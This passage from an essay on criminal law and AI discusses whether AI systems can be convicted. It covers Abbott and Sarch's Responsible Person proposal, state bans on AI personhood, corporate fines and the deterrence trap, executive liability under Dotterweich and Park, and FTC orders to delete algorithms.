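The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg would pass this test easily, since its software planned to steer around her. Recklessness, which Abbott and Sarch define as awareness of a substantial risk, is less clear. The software delayed braking after predicting a bicycle in its path, which looks like awareness of a risk followed by inaction. But Uber's engineers had built in the delay, so a finding of recklessness would be about their decision.

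An AI might know a fact if it confirms the fact when asked, revises its plans when it receives contrary information, and otherwise behaves as if the fact were practically certain. Today's chatbots are easy to question, but their answers can change with the wording, so a court would do better to rely on what the system did.

Abbott and Sarch also suggest adapting the collective knowledge doctrine from the Bank of New England case, read narrowly to require fault. If developers were reckless in designing or testing an AI that later caused harm, a court could treat the AI as reckless. This approach has the same weakness as attributing the makers' mental states to the AI, because both need a culpable developer.

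A behavioural test may also produce arbitrary results. Abbott and Sarch imagine a car whose readable code amounts to a rule to run over anyone who makes a rude gesture at it. A second car does the same because of machine learning that nobody can explain. If prosecutors could prove intent only from readable code, only the first car would be convicted, even though both behaved identically.

Even a convicted AI might be impossible to punish. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart defined punishment as involving pain or other consequences "normally considered unpleasant", and an AI without feelings would not find anything unpleasant. Abbott and Sarch reply that the consequences only have to be normally considered unpleasant, even if the offender does not mind them. The Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik wanted to go to prison, but his sentence was still a punishment. Abbott and Sarch's stronger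 reply is that a court could convict an AI without punishing it. That would preserve the public condemnation, but a conviction with no sentence would be little more than an official statement that something terrible had happened.

### Does the blame always belong to a human?

Another objection is that an AI's apparent guilt can always be reduced to the guilt of the people involved with it. Critics of corporate liability make the same argument about companies. They argue that in every oil spill someone skipped a safety check, wrote a bad procedure or pushed staff to cut corners, so there is no need to blame the company as well.

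Abbott and Sarch answer that this confuses moral blame with legal guilt. To trace every harm to a guilty individual, the law would have to criminalise momentary lapses of attention, slightly wrong priorities and failures to question colleagues. Investigators would then have reason to search an organisation's internal affairs whenever its software caused harm. A sensible legal system does not punish such small faults, so for some serious harms no individual will be guilty.

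That is convincing about individuals, but it does not show that the AI should be charged. If small faults by many employees add up to a serious failure, their company is a more natural defendant. It had some power to prevent the failure, and offences such as corporate manslaughter already exist for this purpose. The argument for charging the AI is strongest where there is no company, as with some open-source software.

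### The Responsible Person

Abbott and Sarch find a coherent case for punishing AI but reject the idea because its drawbacks are too great. Courts would need either a new fiction of AI mens rea, with expert testimony to apply it, or a new class of strict-liability offences. Charging an AI would also mean making it a legal person. That status could carry duties without rights, but Abbott and Sarch worry about "rights creep", the tendency of legal persons to gain rights over time. In 1933 Justice Brandeis of the U.S. Supreme Court warned that companies with too many rights might come to dominate the state. The Court has since extended companies' rights to political speech and recognised a for-profit company's claim to religious belief.

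They would instead designate a Responsible Person, a human or company that answers for the AI. They considered requiring everyone who makes or uses an AI to register one, but it is hard to predict which systems might commit crimes, and registering all of them could cost more than it was worth. They prefer a default rule under which the Responsible Person for a commercial product would be the manufacturer or supplier. Otherwise it would be the owner, then the developer if there is no owner, then the user if nobody can identify the developer. If one AI creates another, responsibility would fall on the owner of the original. If a company owns the AI and names an individual, that person would have to be an executive, so that the company could not use a junior employee as a "fall guy".

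The Responsible Person would have statutory duties to supervise the AI, and would commit a crime by breaching them negligently or recklessly. That person would be convicted for their own conduct. Abbott and Sarch also consider strict criminal liability, perhaps with fines only, but have serious reservations about convicting people who did nothing wrong.

In the Harvard case, the firm that supplied the shopping program might have a duty to restrict where the program could buy things and to check unusual orders. If the firm neglected this duty, a prosecutor could charge it without proving that anyone foresaw radioactive material. If the firm did everything the law required, nobody would be guilty of a crime. The proposal therefore makes Hard AI Crime rarer, by turning more carelessness into an offence, but does not eliminate it. This seems about right, although the default rule is less clear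 when one firm supplies the model and another supplies the product built on it. The same difficulty arises with employed algorithms.

Several premises behind this conclusion date from 2019 and need rechecking. Abbott and Sarch wrote that all AI was narrow, meaning that a system built to play Go could not translate French unless someone programmed it to, and that most experts thought general AI was at least a couple of decades away. A single model can now translate, write software and operate a computer, and AI agents work on long tasks without anyone checking each step. An agent could buy something illegal without first learning an unexpected skill. This makes such incidents more likely but also easier to foresee, which strengthens the case for supervisory duties.

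They also thought that AI, as it then operated, probably would not respond to punishment. Current models can read a law and take it into account, but this is far from evidence that convicting one system would change how another behaves. Their conclusion depends most on Hard AI Crime being rare. They found no evidence that it was common and said that the balance might change as AI did more. Finding out whether it is rare now would require counting the cases.

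The premise that AI has no interests is also less secure. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) notes that the AI company Anthropic describes its model's moral status as "deeply uncertain". Abbott and Sarch acknowledge that matters would be different if AI could feel pleasure and pain. Strict liability, their easiest way around the mens rea problem, would then be much harder to defend because it might punish an innocent being.

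### Making AI a legal person

Companies show that a legal person does not need a body or consciousness. The law can also give different legal persons different rights. A company can own property and make contracts but cannot vote or marry. In a 2017 report, the European Parliament suggested considering "electronic personality" for some robots, mainly to deal with civil liability. More than 150 experts signed an open letter opposing the idea.

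Bryson, Diamantis and Grant argued the same year that the costs of AI personhood outweigh its benefits. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, summarise their concern that companies would shift responsibility onto an AI whose punishment achieves nothing. A company has people who can defend it and assets that a court can seize, but an AI might have neither. If money were set aside for the AI, a court could take nothing more once it ran out.

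The corporate precedent supports this worry. People use companies to limit their liability, and courts only occasionally hold the owners liable for what a company owes. The International Tin Council, an organisation created by states, ran up debts in the tin market and became insolvent when the price collapsed. Its creditors could not recover the money from the member states, because their contracts were with the Council. An AI with legal personality could leave victims in the same position. Diamantis's part in this argument is consistent with his other work, where he proposes using the AI's conduct to convict the company and never treats the AI as a defendant.

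Some American states have ruled out AI personhood by statute. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, according to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026). Under it, AI, animals, inanimate objects and environmental elements "shall not be granted personhood". In 2024, Utah barred governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI. State prosecutors in Idaho and Utah therefore cannot charge an AI unless the legislature changes the law. Companies remain legal persons in both states, although the sponsor of the Utah bill told a committee that the bill limited personhood to human beings.

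The Regulatory Review counts at least nine states that have introduced or enacted laws of this kind, including North Dakota in 2023. Liebman found that North Dakota's lawmakers removed the ban before passing the bill, so the law only defines "person" for interpreting statutes. Oklahoma's House passed such a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. Missouri's *HB 1769* would declare all AI systems non-sentient and deny them any form of legal personhood.

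Sources conflict on whether Tennessee has enacted a bill excluding AI from personhood. AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it, but The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in late June. According to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), the bill excludes AI from the terms "human being", "life" and "natural person". If that is all it does, it may do little to settle whether an AI can be charged, because a company is not a natural person either and can still be prosecuted.

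A later legislature can repeal a ban on AI personhood, so The Regulatory Review overstates its objection that these laws close the question permanently. The bans may also be easier to get around than they look. Abbott and Sarch cite an argument by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern that American statutes on limited liability companies allow a company to exist without human members while software directs it. If he is right, a prosecutor could charge the company, which is already a legal person, despite the ban. But there might be no human in the company whose state of mind a court could attribute to it.

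### Does the public want AI punished?

People have punished non-humans before. Wilson (2024), in *Governing "Things"*, describes a 1494 French case in which a court heard witnesses and then sentenced a pig to hang for killing a child. The sentence was partly meant to make an example of the pig, though the court presumably did not expect to deter other pigs.

Ungless and colleagues reviewed the research on whether people feel similarly about AI. They found plenty of evidence that people blame AI for harm, though usually less than they blame a human for the same act. They found very little on whether people want to punish AI. The most direct evidence comes from studies by Lima and colleagues. Participants thought AI systems were moderately responsible for harm and said they wanted to punish them. But most were unwilling to let an AI own assets or have legal independence, which the researchers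 regarded as preconditions for punishment. Participants also doubted that punishment would work as retribution or deter the AI from repeating its mistakes. At most, they thought it might reform the system.

People's behaviour can be more punitive than their stated views. In an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra, participants who found that a computer program had given them an unfair share of a common fund gave up some of their own reward so that the computer would get less. They later acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer. The experiment is weak evidence of what a bereaved family would want from a court, because it involved money in a game and not a death.

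Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap" if the legal response to AI harm does not meet public expectations. Punishing a developer may not close this gap. In *Revenge against Robots*, Mulligan (2018) argues that victims may need to see the robot itself punished, because people want revenge on whatever appears to have hurt them.

Some of Mulligan's own evidence counts against charging the AI itself. One study she cites found revenge satisfying when the wrongdoer both suffered and recognised that the suffering resulted from their earlier actions. An AI can produce an apology on request, but few victims would take that as recognition. Mulligan also notes that victims can get satisfaction from telling their story in court and from an authority's judgment that someone wronged them. A trial of the company that built or ran the AI could provide both.

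## Choosing the penalty and who should bear it

A court that convicts a company cannot send it to prison, so it has to choose another penalty. Lord Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor of England, is said to have complained that a corporation has "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". Church courts used to excommunicate corporations, until Pope Innocent IV forbade the practice in the thirteenth century because a corporation had no soul.

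### Why fines may not deter

A fine is the obvious alternative, but Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, explains how it can fail. Suppose a company considers a crime that would bring in $1 million. If it cares only about money, it will commit the crime unless

fine × chance of conviction > gain

If a crime would gain a company $1 million, the fine needed to deter it must exceed $4 million when the chance of conviction is 25%, and $12.5 million when the chance is 8%. But a company worth $10 million can lose only what it has, so a threatened fine of $12.5 million deters it no more than one of $10 million. Once the chance of conviction falls below 10%, no fine can deter this company. Coffee calls this the "deterrence trap".

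Coffee thinks most corporate crimes are easy to conceal, partly because the victims often do not know they were harmed. He treats price-fixing as a partial exception, since a cartel usually involves many firms and employees who could expose it. Pricing software may remove that exception, because if competing retailers' programs arrive at the same inflated price, as in one of Diamantis's examples, there may be no conspirators to talk. The programs probably leave better records than a cartel would, but those records help only after someone starts investigating.

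The person who decides to break the law may also have different interests from the company that pays the fine. Suppose a crime carries a 40% risk of discovery, which is more than the company would accept. A middle manager with a 50% chance of being fired if the division misses its profit target may still think the crime is worth the risk. Coffee believes that most corporate crime starts at the lower and middle levels, where head office sets the target and lets the division decide how to meet it. A company that gives an AI a sales target and few other constraints creates a similar arrangement, although the AI has no job to lose.

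Finally, fines reduce the value of a company's shares, so they fall on innocent shareholders, as New York Central's lawyers complained. Some shareholders who profited from the crime will have sold their shares before the conviction, and the buyers will bear the loss. If the fine is large enough to threaten the company, employees and creditors may suffer too. Judges and prosecutors know this, which is one reason large companies often settle without a conviction.

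One remedy Coffee considers is an "equity fine", in which the company would issue new shares to a fund for victims instead of paying cash. Because the shares carry a claim on future profits, the penalty could exceed the company's available cash. It would also do less harm to employees and creditors than a cash fine would. Existing shareholders would still bear the loss, because each of their shares would be worth less.

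Coffee concludes that prosecutors should pursue both the company and the guilty individuals. They can often use the same evidence against both, and each defendant has a reason to give evidence against the other in return for leniency.

### What changes when the offender is an AI

An AI owns nothing, so the deterrence trap applies to it fully. Abbott and Sarch mention censure, deactivation and reprogramming as possible punishments, along with penalties for the people or companies involved. They expect any deterrence to work on the AI's developers, owners and users, who would lose money or the use of the system.

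When a court orders an AI deactivated as punishment, the size of the penalty depends on what the AI is worth, which may have little to do with what it did. Deactivating a cheap shopping program that had caused several students' deaths would cost its owner almost nothing, while deactivating a hospital's diagnostic system over a minor offence might hurt many patients. A court that fines the owner directly can at least match the fine to the harm.

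Abbott and Sarch call the harm that punishing AI does to innocent people "spillover". They think it counts against punishing AI but does not make the punishment illegitimate. The comparison with companies supports this view. Courts fine companies even though shareholders lose money, just as they imprison parents even though their children suffer, because the courts are not blaming the shareholders or the children.

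This answer is reasonable but weaker for AI than for companies. When an employee commits a crime, the owners can usually blame poor supervision and demand better. In a Hard AI Crime, everyone may have taken reasonable care. The owner could have avoided the loss only by not using the AI, so the penalty might discourage people from using AI at all without making any system safer.

### Fines and credit for compliance

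American federal courts set many corporate fines with a formula from Chapter 8 of the federal sentencing guidelines, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025). The formula rewards companies for trying to prevent crime. The court starts with a base fine, which is the greatest of three amounts: the company's gain, the loss it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly caused, and a figure from a table based on the seriousness of the offence.

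The court then calculates a culpability score, starting every company at five points. It adds points if senior people were involved, or if the company has offended before, violated a court order or obstructed justice. It subtracts three points if the company had an effective compliance programme, which is a system for preventing and detecting crime. It subtracts two if the company cooperated fully and accepted responsibility, or five if the company also reported the offence promptly, before an investigation was imminent. The score determines the minimum and maximum multipliers for the base fine.

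With a base fine of $10 million, the results are:

| Circumstances | Score | Fine range |
|---|---|---|
| A top executive took part, in a company with at least 5,000 employees | 10 | $20–40 million |
| No adjustments | 5 | $10–20 million |
| Full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | 3 | $6–12 million |
| Effective compliance programme | 2 | $4–8 million |
| Compliance programme, full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | 0 | $0.5–2 million |
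| No programme, but prompt self-reporting, full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | 0 | $0.5–2 million |

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2026 Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines, Policy Statements, and Official Commentary* (2026) raised the amounts in the table of base fines for inflation. For offences committed since 1 November 2026, a $10 million base fine corresponds to offence level 27 instead of 28. The multipliers did not change.

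Even after this large discount, the court must add to the fine any gain that the company has not paid back through restitution or other remedies. If the $10 million was the company's profit and it has repaid nothing, even the company with the lowest score owes between $10.5 million and $12 million. That may still not deter the crime, because at Coffee's 8% chance of conviction, the expected cost of a $12 million penalty is less than $1 million, against a gain of $10 million. The formula for the range does not account for how likely the crime was to stay hidden. Courts can also reduce a fine that a company cannot pay, so the guidelines leave the deterrence trap in place.

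The formula might treat a company more leniently if software committed the crime. The extra points for involvement depend on what individuals did, and the guidelines define an agent as an individual. If no senior person took part in the AI's conduct, condoned it or was wilfully ignorant of it, the company avoids up to five points and the rule that usually takes away compliance credit when senior people are involved. The loss caused by the AI may also not count towards the base fine unless the court finds that the company caused it at least recklessly. The loss can still affect the seriousness of a fraud. Some of this leniency is deserved, since a company is worse if its managers joined in the fraud. But it adds to Diamantis's worry that the law rewards companies for automating too early.

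Federal prosecutors also consider compliance programmes when deciding whether to charge a company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells them to ask whether a programme is well designed and whether the company applies it "earnestly and in good faith", with enough resources and authority. The 2024 version added questions about AI. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, these include how the company governs its use of AI and whether it manages AI risks as part of its wider risk management. Prosecutors should also ask what controls the company uses to check that its AI is reliable and lawful, and what standard of human decision-making it compares the AI with.

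*AI and Corporate Compliance* (Blikshteyn, Newman and Issar, 2026) shows that lawyers were still using this version to advise companies in March 2026. Some compliance professionals were unhappy with it because its questions appeared to make their teams responsible for the safe use of AI, according to Nicodemus in *Worries DOJ is dumping AI responsibilities on compliance departments in ECCP update*. Many in the field thought the Justice Department was setting out its expectations because Congress seemed reluctant to legislate. A compliance officer can write a policy on AI, but usually cannot tell whether a model follows it.

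Critics often say that compliance programmes can be cosmetic. A company can buy training courses, publish a code of conduct and appoint an ethics officer without changing how anyone works. Uber's ban on phones was nearly cosmetic, because the company rarely checked that it was followed. For AI, a cosmetic measure might be a long risk assessment that no engineer reads.

Courts do not seem to grant the credit for an effective compliance programme easily. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations* shows that federal courts sentenced 110 organisations in fiscal year 2025, 36 of them under the fine formula. Only one of the 36 had an effective compliance programme. But the figures leave out companies that avoided conviction through a deferred or non-prosecution agreement, and those may be the companies whose programmes impressed prosecutors, rightly or wrongly. The other 74 fell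 outside the formula, which does not cover crimes such as environmental offences and homicide. If a federal court convicted a company of a killing by its AI, the judge would have to set the fine under the general sentencing statutes.

### Convicting executives

The threat of prison does not depend on how much money the offender has. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an American court can convict an executive of certain strict-liability offences because the executive had the authority to prevent them. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the executive took part in the offence or knew about it.

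The doctrine comes from *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some of the drugs it shipped were adulterated or misbranded, and shipping them was a crime under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction 5–4. The Court reasoned that Congress had put the risk on people who could at least find out about the danger, rather than on a public that could not protect itself.

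*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the doctrine to the head of a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, wrote to Park about them, and found more on a later visit. Park said he had relied on subordinates to fix the problem. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $250. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction because Park had the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. The Court also recognised a defence for an officer who was "powerless" to prevent a violation.

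This addresses Coffee's point about conflicting interests, because the executive who sets the targets now has a personal reason to ask how the staff will meet them. It also reaches people whom prosecutors often miss. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, prosecutors separately indicted at least one related individual in 62% of the 2025 cases, but 54% of the individuals charged were not high-level officials, and some of them may not have worked for the company. In the Uber case, the only person charged was the operator in the car.

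The doctrine applies only where a statute creates an offence without mens rea, and most of the leading cases concern food and drugs. Under the food and drug statute, a first offence without intent to defraud is a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of one year in prison. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two egg producers after a salmonella outbreak, but one judge dissented. Small fines like Park's are unlikely to deter executives, while longer prison sentences would deter more but be harder to justify when convicting someone who did not know of the violation.

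The food and drug statute could already support a few AI cases, because it covers medical devices, which legally include some software that analyses scans or diagnoses disease. If a company shipped an adulterated or misbranded AI device, prosecutors could charge the executive responsible. The best-known general AI laws are less useful to prosecutors, because California's 2025 statute on frontier AI developers relies on civil penalties and the European Union's AI Act relies mainly on administrative fines.

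A legislature could, for example, make it an offence to release a high-risk system without required tests. This would go further than Abbott and Sarch's Responsible Person proposal, which normally requires negligence or recklessness. Executives would probably plead that they were powerless because nobody could predict what the model would do. That defence should usually fail if they could have delayed releasing the model or withdrawn it. The defence is stronger for an executive whose company merely bought the software and had no warning of a problem.

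### Deleting the model

A court can stop an AI much more completely than it can stop a company, by ordering its owner to delete it. The closest existing remedy is algorithmic disgorgement, an order to delete a model or algorithm built with unlawfully obtained or used data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, has obtained several such orders, all of them civil, and none required a finding that anyone had committed a crime.

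According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the FTC first used this remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. The January 2021 settlement with Everalbum made the remedy better known. Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. The settlement required it to delete, within ninety days, "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the improperly used data.

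Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that a model's abilities come from its training data, so the company would have kept the benefit if it had deleted only the photos. In 2022 the FTC obtained a similar order against the weight-loss company WW, which had collected children's data without their parents' consent. In 2023 it settled with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same.

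The instruction to third parties matters because models are easy to copy. An order binds the company that receives it, but it cannot recover a model that thousands of strangers have already downloaded. Derived models are even harder to cover. If a company adapts an Everalbum model for a new purpose, the new model was arguably developed "in part" with the same photos. If it trains a separate model on the old one's answers, the connection to the photos is weaker, although the new model may keep much of the benefit. A broad reading of the wording could require a company to delete every later version of its product, while a narrow reading would let it keep what it had gained.

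Deletion can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. It takes the model away from the developer, but also from any business that has built its customer service on it. The deterrence trap still applies to deletion, because the model is part of the developer's wealth and the developer cannot lose more than it has.

The FTC has become less willing to use such remedies. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to review actions taken under the previous administration's AI policy (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). On 22 December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, because it found that the case had unduly burdened AI innovation (Ensor and Feldman, 2026, *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC*). The order had restricted a tool for writing customer reviews but did not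 require deletion. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, reads the decision as a sign that the agency will want evidence of consumer harm before it calls a practice unfair.

Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote FTC commissioner Mark Meador as saying on 30 March 2026 that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". He added that all options remained available, but that a remedy had to solve the problem. The same day, the FTC announced a settlement in which the dating companies OkCupid and Match agreed to stop allegedly deceptive data practices.

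Even a willing FTC could not use algorithmic disgorgement against most AI crime, because the remedy depends on how the developer obtained or used the data. The shopping program in Abbott and Sarch's Harvard example might have learned to buy radioactive material from lawful data. Criminal probation would suit such cases better, because the U.S. Sentencing Commission's guidelines let a judge order a company on probation to reduce the risk of future harm from its offence. The commentary gives a product recall as an example, and withdrawing or deleting a dangerous model seems close to that. The order would also have to cover replacements, since a company that still had the data and the training code could build much the same model again.
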